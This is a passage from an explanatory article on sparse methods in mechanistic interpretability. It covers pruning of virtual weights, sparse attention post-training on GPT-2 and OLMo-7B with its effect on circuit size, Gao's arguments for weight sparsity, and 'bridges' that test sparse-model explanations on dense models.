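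Removing 85% of the virtual weights still leaves about 50 million, or 17 times as many as the original model has parameters. Nearly half of the virtual weights in a random sample improved the predictions at least slightly, so a better way of choosing which to remove would probably not help much. This result supports the view that dense models contain a lot of removable clutter, but it also shows that removing the clutter is not enough to make a model easy to understand. Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that researchers need better units than tokens and features, with far fewer useful connections between them.

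### Sparse attention

Researchers can also leave the weights dense and limit how much information moves between tokens. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, take an existing model and add a gate to each pair of tokens in every attention head, the unit that computes one pattern of attention. A closed gate stops information from passing between the two tokens in that head. They then train the model further to minimise the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss close to a chosen target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the target and decreases when it is above.

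| Model | Original loss | Loss with sparse attention | Attention connections in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

After the extra training, OLMo-7B did about as well as before on a range of standard tests. It has seven billion parameters, far more than any model Gao and colleagues trained. The training also made circuits smaller. In GPT-2, the circuit for copying a letter from earlier in a sequence shrank from 61 attention heads to nine. Across four further experiments, the circuits had between 5 and 97 times fewer attention connections but only 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads, so the improvement again looks larger when measured in connections than in units.

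Draye and colleagues' method opens different gates for different text but leaves the weight matrices dense, so it isn't a form of weight sparsity. A head with a clear attention pattern can still copy information that is hard to interpret. Draye and colleagues suggest combining their method with sparse weights.

Draye and colleagues' way of setting the penalty could also be useful for L1, though they did not try it on weights. A researcher could choose an acceptable loss instead of choosing λ, and let training raise λ until the loss reaches that level. This would make it easier to compare L1 with other methods at equal loss.

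### What each side answers

Those who prefer to decompose dense models can object that these are the models people use, and that understanding a small sparse one may not help explain them. Gao and colleagues reply that similar circuits may appear in both, as the shared mistake on long lists suggests. They also found that the same tokens tend to be difficult for both kinds of model.

In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the same work, Gao defends sparse weights as a straightforward way to be sure that interactions are sparse and free of interference weights. Gao concedes that this has "a terrible cost" in computing, and accepts the disadvantage of having to train a new model in order to get clean circuits. Sparse weights guarantee only that there are few connections. The neurons they connect may still have several unrelated meanings,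 as the polysemantic nodes in the larger circuits show.

Gao and colleagues also train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In one test, they found a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and passed the change through a bridge. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. The results are preliminary, but bridges offer a way to test an explanation from a sparse model on the dense model that people want to understand.
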